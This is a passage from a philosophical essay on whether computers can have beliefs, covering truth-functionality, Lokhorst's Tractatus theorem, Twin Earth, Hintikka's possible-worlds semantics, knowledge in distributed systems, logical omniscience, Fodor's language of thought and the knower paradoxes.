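His device contains several simple recognisers, each of which reads a string of symbols and accepts it if the recogniser finishes in a final state. An executive program monitors the recognisers and has a table of their rules. When a recogniser reaches a smudged or unclear symbol, it stops, and the executive checks whether any continuation could lead to a final state. If none could, the executive rejects the string. Otherwise, it randomly picks a symbol that keeps a final state within reach, treats the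 unclear symbol as that one, and lets the recogniser continue.

For example, suppose a recogniser that accepts only the word DOOR is reading a sign whose third letter is smudged. It can accept the word only if that letter is an O, so it treats the smudge as an O, reads the R and accepts. If the sign actually says DOER, it does the same thing and gets the word wrong. "The device takes the third letter to be an O" is then true whether or not the letter is an O, although every step is an ordinary computation.

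Nelson says that he has specified this device without designing it. He also objects to Israel's description of its executive as a modified Moore machine, because his main arguments require something more powerful. The recognisers, though, have to be weaker than general-purpose computers, since no procedure can always tell whether a general-purpose computer will reach a final state. Chisholm could still ask why we should say that the device takes the smudge to be an O, when it has only gone into the state an O would have put it in. In other words, he could ask what makes that state about letters at all. The same question arises about the robot's register.

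### Brains made of simple units

In the same letter Nelson counts both brains and digital computers as finite sequential machines, at least in what they can do in practice. If he is right, the argument for incoherence applies to us as well. A simplified model of a nerve cell fires when enough of its inputs are active. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to be active, and "or" if it needs only one. An input that stops a cell from firing provides "not". Suppose Ann's brain were a network of such cells. It would compute only truth-functions, and "Ann believes that p" would still not be a truth-function of p, so by the same argument she would not believe that Paris is the capital of France.

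The voltages of real nerve cells vary continuously and the timing of their signals matters, so a defender of the argument could say that the brain does not compute truth-functions. This doesn't restore the argument, because the voltages in Ann's brain depend on earlier voltages and on signals from her senses, and the truth of "Ann believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia" is still not a function of whether Sydney *is* the capital. If that mismatch doesn't prevent Ann from believing things, it is hard to see why it should prevent a computer from doing so. There may be some reason why continuous voltages can support belief and bits can't, but it would have to concern voltages and bits, not the logic of belief reports.

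This comparison shows that the argument against machine belief would prove the same thing about a creature that obviously believes things. It doesn't assume that people are computers. Nelson believes they are, but Israel is unimpressed by one of Nelson's arguments, which is roughly that digital computers are automata and share much intelligent behaviour with humans, so humans are automata too.

### Lokhorst's theorem

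The robot and its door make a very small world. Lokhorst proves a similar result for any world that fits his formal version of the *Tractatus*. Leaving out the algebra, the proof goes as follows:

1. A state-description is a list that says, for every elementary sentence, whether it is true or false. Wittgenstein held that such a list describes the world completely, so no two possible worlds fit the same one.
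2. On Lokhorst's reading of belief reports, "Ann thinks that p" is true in a world if the situations that make up Ann there include a picture with the sense that p.
3. So once we have fixed what the pictures represent, and which situations make up Ann in each world, every world settles whether Ann thinks that p.
4. Each state-description fits only one world, so it settles the matter too.

The truth value of the report is therefore a function of the truth values of all the elementary sentences together, though not of the truth value of p alone. Philosophers would say that Ann's thoughts *supervene* on the elementary facts, meaning that her thoughts can't differ unless some elementary fact does.

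"And" has the same truth table whatever the sentences it joins mean. Lokhorst calls compounds of this kind *determinate* truth-functions of the elementary sentences. Belief reports are *indeterminate* truth-functions. An interpretation specifies what the pictures stand for and which situations belong to Ann. Under any one interpretation, the truth of a report about her beliefs is a function of the truth of the elementary sentences, but the function may differ between interpretations. At the extremes, every report of Ann's thoughts is false under an interpretation that gives her no pictures, and true under one that counts every situation as part of her.

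If a 1 in the robot's register means that the door is open, "M believes that the door is open" is true in the first and third rows of the table. If a 1 means that the door is shut and a 0 means that it is open, the report is true in the second and fourth rows. Either way, the report is a truth-function of the two bits. But someone who knew only that the door was shut and that the register contained 1 couldn't tell whether the robot was right about the door, because the two bits don't determine what a 1 means.

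The theorem rests mostly on the assumption that two worlds in which the same elementary sentences are true can't differ in any other way. Anyone who thinks that two physically identical worlds could differ in what people believe will reject this, or will say that some elementary facts aren't physical. Lokhorst admits that his result is very general and not very illuminating, but replies that supervenience is a hazardous enough claim already, and that finding more specific connections between thoughts and elementary facts is a job for empirical science. The theorem shows that a belief report can fail to be a truth-function of its embedded sentence even in a world where the elementary sentences settle everything. This is enough to block the step from premise 2 to the conclusion, though it doesn't show that any computer believes anything.

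### Finite and infinite worlds

Even if the elementary facts fix what Ann thinks, it is a further question whether we could *define* "Ann thinks that p" using only elementary sentences. Lokhorst's answer depends on how many states of affairs there are. (A state of affairs is what an elementary sentence describes.)

If there are only finitely many, say n, then there are 2ⁿ possible worlds. We can go through them, pick out the ones where Ann thinks that p, write down the state-description of each, and join the descriptions with "or". For the robot, where n is 2, this gives

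(door open and register 1) or (door shut and register 1),

which simplifies to "register 1". The definition holds only under an interpretation, and here the interpretation is our stipulation about what a 1 means.

If there are infinitely many states of affairs, this method generally fails. The report still picks out a set of possible worlds, but there are now more sets of worlds than sentences, even in Lokhorst's language, which allows some infinitely long sentences. Most sets therefore have no sentence to define them. Even longer sentences could define them, but Lokhorst says that such definitions would be totally uninformative and that nothing in the *Tractatus* permits them.

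Lokhorst originally took the number to be infinite, because Wittgenstein writes of "infinite logical space" at 4.463. In a 1992 appendix he quotes a letter from the logician Georg Kreisel, who recalled telling Wittgenstein, probably in 1942, that he found the *Tractatus* compelling only if there were finitely many simple objects. According to Kreisel, Wittgenstein was pleased and answered that he had been thinking of the primitive case and that the rest would look after itself. Lokhorst finds this hard to reconcile with 4.463, but his system can easily be changed to assume finitely many objects, and belief reports then become definable.

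A digital computer has finitely many bits. If we fix the code, so that the bits alone determine what the machine believes, we can always define "M believes that p" in terms of them, however large the rest of the universe is. In practice the definition would usually be impractical. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, and a list of the states in which the machine believes that the door is open would not show what those states have in common. It might well be more useful to say that the machine believes the door is open.

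### Twin Earth

So far the code has been fixed in advance, but what a state represents may depend on what is around it. Hilary Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a different substance, which he calls XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". Suppose that in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earth speaker called Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth were exactly alike in their feelings and in everything they said to themselves. Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" still applied to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ. If so, what goes on inside a speaker does not determine what his words apply to.

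Machines can have twins too. Suppose a factory makes two identical robots, and the buyers connect one robot's sensor to a front door and the other's to the door of a cold store. Each robot has a register containing 1, and all their other bits match. If the connection helps determine what the 1 means, the first robot believes that the front door is open and the second believes that the cold store is open, so the truth of these belief reports is not a function of each robot's own bits alone.

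This suggests a better argument for incoherence than the original one. The argument is that everything true of a computer is a truth-function of its bits, but what it believes would not be, so computers have no beliefs. The first premise is false, because a computer's bits don't settle whether it is in Paris, belongs to a hospital or is connected to a front door. The argument also applies to Oscar, whose brain would not settle what he thinks about water, and nobody concludes that Oscar has no thoughts.

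Twin Earth requires a change to Lokhorst's model, in which an element of thought stands for the same object in every possible world. To let the surroundings affect what the robot's register means, we have to let the object vary from world to world. The general result still holds, provided that the world's elementary facts include whatever the meaning depends on, such as the wiring and the contents of the lakes. The belief report is then a function of the machine and its surroundings together, so we lose the short definition in terms of the machine's own bits.

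### What the register means

Lokhorst thinks the main weakness of Wittgenstein's theory is its account of where meanings come from. He reads Wittgenstein as saying that pictures get their meanings from a "metaphysical subject" that is not part of the world. Modern theories explain meaning through causes instead, which Wittgenstein could not have done because he regarded belief in causality as a superstition.

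Chisholm's objection to a definition by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap shows what is wrong with the obvious causal account, on which a 1 in the register means that the door is open because open doors put it there. Carnap had suggested, roughly, that what a word means for a speaker is the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. But suppose Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, takes it for a dog and is willing to call it "Hund". The fox has met the condition, so "Hund" would have to apply to foxes, and Karl would not have made a mistake. It would not help to say that the condition is the one things *usually* meet when Karl uses the word, because if he has seen only one fox, and called it "Hund", his word "Fuchs" would not apply to it. Chisholm thought the natural repair was to say that Karl must *believe* that the thing meets the condition, but this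 uses the notion we were trying to explain. Carnap later conceded that we should define what words designate in terms of belief.

Hans Reichenbach's definition has a similar problem. He suggested that a person takes something to be a dog if he is in a bodily state that he is in whenever a dog stimulates his senses. Chisholm points out that being alive is such a state. Likewise, the robot would count as believing that the door is open whenever it was switched on.

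Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argues that a program by itself can't constitute a mind, because a program is defined by its formal symbols and minds have contents of their own. The twin robots partly support this, since they run the same program with different doors. But a robot also has a sensor and wheels, and these too could give its register a meaning. Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, replies to Searle that computation still seems able to explain intentionality in both brains and machines. Searle and Dyer disagree about where content comes from, and neither position depends on whether "believes" is truth-functional.

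Suppose the robot's sensor detects light from the corridor, and somebody shines a torch at it while the door is shut. The register changes to 1 and the robot sets off across the room. The robot has a false belief if the 1 means that the door is open, but a true one if it means that there is light on the sensor. The second interpretation makes it harder to explain why the robot is going to push the door, which gives us some reason to prefer the first, but every bit in the machine is the same under both interpretations.

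## Belief and knowledge as truth across possible situations

If we stipulate what a 1 in the robot's register counts as, we can say when one report about one machine is true. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka offered a general rule in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. On his analysis, "A believes that p" is true if p holds in every situation compatible with what A believes. Logicians call these situations possible worlds, though a "world" here may be no more than one possible state of a door.

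Hintikka assumed that when we ascribe an attitude to someone, we divide the possible worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that don't. In 1969 he called this assumption "slightly oversimplified" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Epistemic Logic*), but he kept it for the rest of his career. The corresponding rule for knowledge is that "a knows that p" is true in a world w if and only if p is true in every world compatible with what a knows at w (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*, 2019).

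### A model with three worlds

Suppose there are only three possible worlds, and w₁ is the actual one.

| | w₁ (actual) | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | true | true |
| The Danube flows through Belgrade | true | true | false |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | true | true |
| Compatible with what Ann believes? | no | yes | yes |

To evaluate "Ann believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia" at w₁, we check whether the embedded sentence is true in the two worlds compatible with her beliefs, w₂ and w₃, rather than in w₁. It is true in both, so the report is true, although Sydney is not the capital. "Ann believes that the Danube flows through Belgrade" is false, because the Danube doesn't flow through Belgrade in w₃. "Ann believes that the Danube does *not* flow through Belgrade" is also false, because it does in w₂. We would expect both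 reports to be false of someone who has never thought about the matter.

The sentences about Paris and the Danube are both true at w₁, but only the report about Paris is true there, so "Ann believes that" is not truth-functional. It still obeys an exact rule. Write ‖p‖ for the set of worlds where p is true, and R(w) for the set of worlds compatible with what Ann believes in w. Then

‖Ann believes that p‖ = {w : every world in R(w) is in ‖p‖}.

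The rule is compositional, meaning that it defines the truth of a belief report in terms of the truth of the embedded sentence, which can itself be a belief report. For example, if Ann has the same beliefs in all three worlds, "Ann believes that she believes that Sydney is the capital" is true at w₁ because the inner report is true at w₂ and w₃.

To find out whether "not p" is true at w₁, we need only the truth value of p at w₁, but for the belief report we need its truth values at w₂ and w₃. Three worlds form eight sets, so there are 8⁸, or 16,777,216, possible operators that map each set of worlds to a set of worlds. Only four of these are truth-functional, and they are the four functions we used Ann's beliefs to rule out at the start.

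None of this defines belief in other terms, since "compatible with what Ann believes" contains the word "believes". It therefore gives no reason to reject Chisholm's doubt that anyone could describe belief without words of that kind. Given a full description of what Ann believes, Hintikka's rule determines which reports about her beliefs are true.

### What separates knowledge from belief

Ann can have a false belief about Sydney because the actual world, w₁, is not compatible with what she believes. If we require every world to be compatible with what the agent believes in that world, the agent can't have false beliefs. The same requirement for knowledge makes "A knows that p" imply p. Logicians get other principles by placing other requirements on which worlds are compatible with which.

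| Principle | Requirement on the worlds | Knowledge | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: if A knows p, then p | each world is compatible with itself | yes | no |
| Consistency: A does not believe a contradiction | at least one world is compatible with each | yes | yes |
| Positive introspection: if A believes p, A believes that she does | if v is compatible with w, and u with v, then u is compatible with w | yes | yes |
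| Negative introspection: if A does not believe p, A believes that she doesn't | if v and u are both compatible with w, then u is compatible with v | yes | yes |

The knowledge versions of the last two principles have "knows" in place of "believes". The standard name for the logic in the knowledge column is S5, and the standard name for the logic in the belief column is KD45.

Negative introspection is the most doubtful of these for people. Ann is sure she knows that Sydney is the capital. She doesn't know it, because it isn't true, but negative introspection implies that she knows she doesn't know it. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, acknowledge that philosophers have argued against the principle "quite vociferously". They reply that there is no one true notion of knowledge and that the right principles depend on the application, and they mostly have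 applications to computers in mind.

### Knowledge in a network

A distributed system is a group of computers that work together by sending each other messages. Designers of these systems often say things like "once the acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver has the packet". Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, noticed that designers reasoned this way in private but left the reasoning out of their proofs, which made the proofs harder to follow. They proposed to make this reasoning precise.

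A run is one possible history of the whole system. A global state is the state of the whole system at one moment of a run, and a processor's local state is the part inside that processor. On one version of the proposal, a processor knows that p if p is true in every global state, across all possible runs, where the processor has its current local state. Stan Rosenschein chose this version for his "situated automata", machines whose states carry information because of how they are connected to their surroundings. Halpern and Moses also allow a processor's knowledge to depend on something other than its current local state, such as everything it has observed so far, in which case it never forgets.

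To say which worlds count, this rule uses only sameness of local state, which an engineer can check, whereas Hintikka's rule uses the word "knows". Every state is the same as itself, so whatever is known is true. Both introspection principles also hold.

The rule can be strict. When the robot M looked at the open door at 8:00, its register changed to 1. But the register still contained 1 at 8:05, after the door had blown shut, so M did not know at 8:00 that the door was open. It knew only that the door had been open when it last looked, and if somebody might shine a torch at the sensor, it did not know even that. With one more bit to show whether it was currently looking, M would have known at 8:00 that the door was open.

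Suppose a sender and a receiver are joined by an unreliable link. The sender transmits one packet. If the packet arrives, the receiver sends back one acknowledgement. Either message may get lost. Let D be "the receiver has the packet", and consider a moment when every message that will arrive has arrived.

| What happened | D | Sender knows D | Receiver knows D | Receiver knows that sender knows D |
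|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet lost | false | false | false | false |
| Packet arrived, acknowledgement lost | true | false | true | false |
| Both arrived | true | true | true | false |

The sender is in the same local state in the top two rows, since in both it has sent a packet and received no reply. D is false in one of those rows, so the sender doesn't know D in either. Once the acknowledgement arrives, the sender is in a state that occurs only in the bottom row, so it knows D. But the receiver is in the same state in the bottom two rows, so it can't know that the sender knows D. The sender would have to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then it wouldn't know whether its second message had arrived.

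Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about the other's knowledge. A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages may always fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without any messages at all. (If all the computers can see one clock, it can still become common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.)

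They apply this to an old puzzle about two generals who will win only if they attack together, and who can communicate only by a messenger the enemy may capture. Suppose a plan needed k + 1 delivered messages. The general who sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other must attack even if it didn't arrive, so k messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument shows that zero messages would be enough, but then one general hasn't heard of any plan and won't attack. So if a plan guarantees that the generals never attack separately, they never attack at all. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a different notion of common knowledge, which can arise in changing situations where the traditional one can't.

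Once we have fixed which runs are possible and what counts as a local state, what the machine knows depends on how its states are related to the rest of the system. Fagin and colleagues call this knowledge "external" because the designer ascribes it and the machine need not compute it or answer questions from it. They are willing to ascribe knowledge even to wires. But the designer's ascriptions can be false. If a fault in the link sometimes produces acknowledgements of packets that never arrived, the sender does not know D in the bottom row, whatever the designer thinks.

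That makes the reports coherent, and sometimes true, but it makes knowledge very easy to have. Halpern and Moses point out that a processor whose view never changes still knows every fact that is true at all points of the system. By the same rule, a stone included in the system would know those facts too. So the sender's knowledge is real information, but having it doesn't require anything like a mind. Someone who denies that computers believe things can accept the whole analysis and say it is about something other than belief.

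### What the reasoning costs

A computer can also do this reasoning about knowledge. To evaluate "the receiver knows that the sender knows D", a program first labels each row of the table with the truth value of D. It uses those labels to work out whether "the sender knows D" is true in each row, and then uses those results to evaluate the whole sentence. According to *Completeness and Complexity*, a chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, the time this method takes for any finite model is at most proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the sentence. The size is the number of states plus, for each agent, the number of ordered pairs of states that the agent can't tell apart. The network example has three states and five such pairs for each of the two computers (counting each state paired with itself), so its size is 13.

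This assumes that the program can quickly look up whether a basic sentence is true in a state. It may be unable to do this if the states are chess positions and the sentence is "White can win from here". The model may also be enormous, even when the system it describes is simple.

A harder problem is satisfiability, deciding whether any model makes a given sentence true in at least one situation. A program that can decide this can also decide whether q follows from p, because q follows from p exactly when "p and not q" is not satisfiable. The table shows how hard satisfiability is for the knowledge and belief principles listed earlier.

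| Language | Difficulty of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| "And", "or" and "not" only | NP-complete |
| Knowledge or belief of one agent | NP-complete |
| Knowledge or belief of two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They are probably harder than NP-complete problems. EXPTIME-complete problems provably take exponential time in the worst case. Richard Ladner proved the one-agent result for S5 in 1977, and Halpern and Moses proved the two-agent result in 1985.

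The one-agent result depends on the fact that a sentence true in some model is also true in a small one. In S5 with one agent, we can assume that the agent can't tell any of the worlds apart. If the sentence is true at some world in such a model, we keep that world. For each part of the form "A knows that q" that is false there, we also keep one world where q is false. We can discard the rest. The number of worlds left is no greater than the length of the sentence, so a program can guess a model of that size and check it. This method doesn't work with several agents, who may have knowledge about each other's knowledge.

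So adding one non-truth-functional operator to ordinary logic doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class. If "believes" were especially difficult for computers because their circuits compute truth-functions, we would expect to see that difficulty here. The problem does become harder when we add a second agent.

### Logical omniscience

The possible-worlds account has a serious fault, which follows from the truth clause in a few steps.

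1. Suppose Ann believes p, and p logically implies q.
2. By the truth clause, p is true in every world compatible with what she believes.
3. Since p implies q, there is no possible world where p is true and q is false.
4. So q is true in every world compatible with what she believes.
5. By the truth clause again, Ann believes q.

Ann therefore believes everything that follows from anything she believes. She also believes every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all worlds. If two sentences are logically equivalent, she believes both or neither, so if she believes that Mary is eating an ice cream, she also believes that Mary is eating an ice cream and John is either eating chips or not. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. It doesn't depend on the principles about truth or introspection, so dropping those principles doesn't avoid it.

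The result is stranger still if all the possible worlds obey arithmetic. It is then true in every world that 8,051 is 83 times 97, so Ann believes it, and so does anyone else who believes anything. On the version for computers, the sender in the network knows it too.

In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1989) agrees that it is "obviously mistaken" to assume that people are logically omniscient, and that this seems to be a grave objection to his whole approach. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways of answering this objection.

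The syntactic approach is the most direct. It replaces the worlds with a list of the sentences that the agent believes. Ann's list can contain p without containing p's consequences. But a list doesn't explain why someone who believes "it is cold and wet" nearly always believes that it is cold. We would have to add "it is cold" to the list separately.

With *awareness*, the agent explicitly believes p only if p is true in all the compatible worlds and she is aware of p. This works well for the ice cream, since somebody who has never heard of John isn't aware of any sentence about him. It works less well for the arithmetic, since Ann may be considering whether 8,051 is 83 times 97 and still have no opinion. We could say that she isn't "aware" of the answer until she has worked it out, but then the explanation depends entirely on awareness, which we haven't explained.

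Another repair adds *impossible worlds*, where logic can fail, so that p and "not p" may both be true. An impossible world where p is true and q is false blocks step 3, even if p implies q. But it is hard to decide which impossible worlds to admit. If we admit all of them, Ann's beliefs need not have any consequences, and she can believe that it is cold and wet without believing that it is cold. If we admit only some, her beliefs may still be closed under whatever rules hold in those worlds. We also lose some of the compositionality that made Hintikka's rule attractive, since we can't work out whether "p and q" is true in a world where the rule for "and" fails.

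*Algorithmic knowledge* suits computers best. On this approach, an agent knows p if its procedure for answering questions returns "yes" when given p. A program that hasn't found the factors of 8,051 doesn't know them, and a better program might. The designer has to choose the procedure and the time allowed, but designers make these choices anyway. An unreliable procedure will sometimes return "yes" for a falsehood, in which case we should speak of belief instead. This repair also depends on how the question is put, because a program may answer "yes" to one sentence and run out of time on an equivalent one, so it departs sharply from treating the content of a belief as a set of worlds.

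### Stalnaker's defence

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that we should keep sets of worlds as the contents of beliefs and reinterpret the examples. On his view, all necessary truths have the same content, and believing it is trivial. Ann instead lacks a belief about a sentence. She doesn't realise that "8,051 is 83 times 97" expresses a truth, and whether it does varies between worlds, since the sentence could have meant something else.

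One difficulty is that Ann may know what the numerals and "times" mean. The truth of the sentence follows from what she knows about its words, so if her beliefs are closed under logic, she should realise that it is true. Stalnaker could answer, using another of his ideas, that a person may have several separate belief states, each consistent and closed under logic, without combining them. Ann might know the rules in one state and the digits in another.

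This describes some computers quite naturally. A hospital might have one database that lists a patient's allergies and another that lists the ingredients of a drug, with no program that compares them. The hospital's system contains both pieces of information but does not act as if it knew that the drug is dangerous for this patient. Separate states can't solve the whole problem, because if a difficult conclusion follows from a single premise, any state that contains the premise also contains the conclusion. Stalnaker would again have to say that the agent fails to recognise what some sentence expresses, and it is doubtful that every failure to draw a conclusion is of that kind.

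### Limited machines and limited people

Logical omniscience is no worse a problem for machines than for people. A computer has a fixed memory and can perform only a limited number of steps per second, but Ann has limits too. Suppose a safe opens only when someone enters the two prime factors of a 600-digit number printed on its door. On the unrepaired account, if Ann and a robot have both read the number and know how the lock works, they both know the combination. If the robot cannot open the safe, that is evidence against the account. It is not evidence that the robot has no beliefs, since we would never draw that conclusion about Ann.

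The machine is easier to deal with in one way, because we can read its program, count the steps it has time for and sometimes say exactly which consequences it will reach. We can't do this for Ann, so we usually rely on a rough sense of what is obvious.

How much the idealisation matters depends on its use. It does no harm, and even helps, in proving that something is impossible. As Halpern and Moses explain, if processors can't perform an action with all the knowledge that their complete histories give them, they can't perform it at all. The generals, for example, could be perfect logicians and still never attack. But an engineer who wants a robot to open the safe can't rely on knowledge that only she has ascribed to it. As Fagin and colleagues say, an agent that has to act on its knowledge must be able to compute it. This robot would therefore have to find the factors.

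## Belief as a relation to an inner sentence

Logical omniscience arises because a set of possible worlds doesn't record how a belief is expressed. Seventy years before Hintikka's book, Frege had a theory that does. He distinguished what a name refers to from its sense, the way the name presents that thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same reference but different senses. Inside a that-clause, Frege held, a word refers to what is ordinarily its sense. So "Hesperus" in the report about Hammurabi doesn't refer to Venus, and Leibniz's law gives us no reason to expect the report to keep its truth value when we replace the name with "Phosphorus".

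Frege extended this to whole sentences. He thought a sentence ordinarily refers to its truth value, which is all that "not" and "and" operate on. In a that-clause, it refers instead to the thought it ordinarily expresses. Ann's sentences about Paris and the Danube are both true, but they express different thoughts, so she can stand in the believing relation to one without the other.

The thought has to be something people can share. We and Galileo both believe that the earth moves, although he might have said "La terra si muove". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege therefore put thoughts in a "third realm", which is neither physical nor psychological. But Ann's belief about Paris can lead her to buy a train ticket, and an abstract thought outside space and time can't cause anything. Frege accepted that thoughts have no effects of their own, but held that we somehow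 grasp them. Sentences look more promising because a written or stored sentence is physical and can have effects.

### From public sentences to inner ones

Rudolf Carnap proposed that "Ann believes that the earth moves" means, roughly, that Ann is disposed to assent to some sentence in some language with the same structure of meanings as "the earth moves". Quine suggested speaking of a relation between a believer and a sentence, which he called "believing true". The believer needn't understand the sentence, so in Quine's terms even a mouse can "fear true" an English sentence about a cat.

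Alonzo Church objected that such analyses fail when translated. If we translate "Ann believes the sentence 'the earth moves'" into German, the quoted words stay in English, and a German who knows no English won't learn what Ann believes. He would learn it from a translation of "Ann believes that the earth moves". *A Sentential Theory for Propositional Attitudes* tries to defend the approach. It analyses "Pierre believes that London is pretty" as "for some sentence 'p', Pierre believes 'p', and 'p' translates to 'London is pretty'", so the sentence Pierre believes can be in French. The paper also treats a quoted sentence as already having its meaning, instead of as a row of letters, which is meant to answer Church's objection.

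Jerry Fodor held that belief is a relation to a sentence in the believer's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he claimed that X believes that p if and only if X stands in a certain relation, believing*, to a mental representation that means that p. Philosophers often picture the relation as a box. An inner sentence meaning that it is raining makes Ann believe that it is raining if it is in her "belief box", and want it to be raining if it is in her "desire box". The boxes stand for different ways of processing a sentence, not places in the brain. This difference in processing explains what makes Ann's picture of a situation a belief instead of a wish, which the *Tractatus* didn't explain.

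In a 1980 essay reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, Fodor added a stronger claim, that mental processes are computations. A computation applies to a representation because of the representation's form, much as a word processor finds a word by its letters. It does not depend on what the representation refers to or whether it is true. If that is right, Ann can have two thoughts with different contents only if they involve inner sentences of different forms.

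### A customer with two identifiers

A simple machine shows how form can explain substitution failure. A shop's database contains these two entries.

| Identifier | Address | Has asked for no offers? |
|---|---|---|
| C-1041 | old email address | yes |
| C-2207 | new email address | no entry |

Both identifiers belong to Maria Lund, who signed up twice. Every night a program sends offers to each customer who hasn't opted out. Maria rang the shop to opt out for C-1041, so the program sends nothing to her old address but still sends an offer to her new one.

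"The system has it on record that C-1041 wants no offers" is true. If we replace "C-1041" with "C-2207", the report becomes false, although both identifiers stand for Maria, because the program compares strings of characters and these two strings differ. If a clerk adds the entry "C-1041 = C-2207", and the program has a rule for copying requests between identical customers, the offers stop. Similarly, Hammurabi would have needed to learn that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus.

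We also need the identifier to predict what the program will do. Someone who knows only that it has a request on record concerning Maria can't tell which address will get the offer. Fodor makes the same point about people. Suppose John wants to meet a certain girl, who in fact lives next door. If he thinks of her as the girl next door, he will probably call on his neighbour. But if he believes that the girl he wants to meet lives in Latvia, we have no reason to expect him to.

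So a machine can exhibit substitution failure, and stored strings and the rules for processing them explain it completely. This removes one supposed reason for calling belief reports about computers incoherent. It doesn't show that the database has beliefs, because two cards in a paper filing cabinet would give us the same pair of reports. The program does more than the cabinet, since it acts on the entries, but sending out offers hardly amounts to having a mental life.

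The example also leaves open what makes "C-1041" stand for Maria. The strings alone don't determine this, just as the twin robots' bits didn't determine which door they were about. Fodor's example is a machine that answers baseball questions. Asked about pitchers, it prints "Robin Roberts, who won 28", but Fodor denies that it has thereby referred to him. The programmer may interpret the words as being about Roberts, but this interpretation makes no difference to the computation.

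Fodor thought that his own thoughts about Roberts were about Roberts because of something about how the two of them were situated in the world. He didn't explain why a machine couldn't be situated in the same way, and he doubted that there would ever be a science of such relations. Elsewhere in the essay he was less strict. Terry Winograd's program discusses and moves blocks that exist only as data, and Fodor remarked that all its beliefs are false, comparing it to "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". But a belief can't be false unless it means something, so either the program's symbols have a meaning after all, or talk of its false beliefs is only a manner of speaking.

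Two thoughts can also have the same form but different content. Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", but only Sam is. If we classify thoughts by form, they have the same thought, which explains why both go to bed. But their thoughts differ in what would make them true, which explains how only Misha can be wrong. Fodor recommends classifying thoughts in both ways. We need both classifications for machines too, since two servers can each store "this server is overloaded" and restart, even though only one was overloaded.

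The inner-sentence account also has trouble with beliefs that nobody has ever put into words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that on the representational view a belief can be stored without being active, as when Ann isn't thinking about Paris. But Ann would say at once that she believes Paris is larger than a teapot, and it seems unlikely that she had a sentence about that in storage. A strict inner-sentence account therefore leaves out some of her beliefs, unlike the possible-worlds account, which gave her too many. A natural repair is to count whatever she can easily derive from her stored sentences. We then have to decide how easy the derivation must be, and the theory no longer says that every belief is an inner sentence.

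### A sentence about its own believer

If "believes" applies to sentences, and sentences have names, nothing seems to prevent us from writing down this one:

S: Ann does not believe S.

If Ann believes S, then S is false, and if she doesn't, then S is true and she has missed a truth. Neither case is a contradiction, since people often make mistakes and miss things. A contradiction follows only if we add assumptions about how good a believer Ann is. Gödel showed how to represent sentences by numbers, and any theory that contains enough arithmetic and a predicate for "Ann believes" will contain a sentence that works like S, so we can't dismiss S as a trick with labels.

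David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the first result of this kind in 1960, about knowledge. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, gives its assumptions, which are as follows:

- Whatever the agent knows is true.
- The agent knows every instance of that principle.
- If arithmetic proves that q follows from p, and the agent knows p, she knows q.

Montague's 1963 result needs only two assumptions, that whatever Ann knows is true and that she knows whatever the theory can prove. With "know" in place of "believe", S becomes "Ann does not know S". If Ann knew S, it would be true, and so she wouldn't know it. Therefore she doesn't know S. But that is S itself, so we have proved S, and by the second assumption she knows it, which is a contradiction.

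We might hope that belief would escape, since beliefs can be false. In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that it doesn't. Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments*, lists axioms that amount to these five assumptions:

1. For every sentence p, Ann believes that if she believes p, then p.
2. If Ann believes "if p then q" and also believes p, she believes q.
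3. Ann believes every theorem of formal arithmetic.
4. If Ann believes p, she believes that she believes p.
5. Ann never believes a contradiction.

None of them requires Ann's beliefs to be true, although the first gives her a great deal of confidence in them. The contradiction takes five steps:

1. Arithmetic proves that S holds if and only if Ann doesn't believe S. By assumption 3, she believes this.
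2. So she believes that if she *doesn't* believe S, then S. By assumption 1, she also believes that if she *does* believe S, then S. S follows either way, so by assumptions 2 and 3 she believes S.
3. By assumption 4, she believes that she believes S.
4. But from S and the equivalence in step 1, it follows that she doesn't believe S. By assumption 2, she believes that too.
5. She therefore believes a contradiction, which assumption 5 rules out.

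Different assumptions about self-knowledge also lead to a contradiction. *Two paradoxes of belief* (Oxford University Press, 2017) drops assumptions 1, 4 and 5 and supposes instead that Ann believes everything we can prove about her belief, and that she is never wrong when she believes that she doesn't believe something. Versions of some of these puzzles go back to the medieval logician Jean Buridan.

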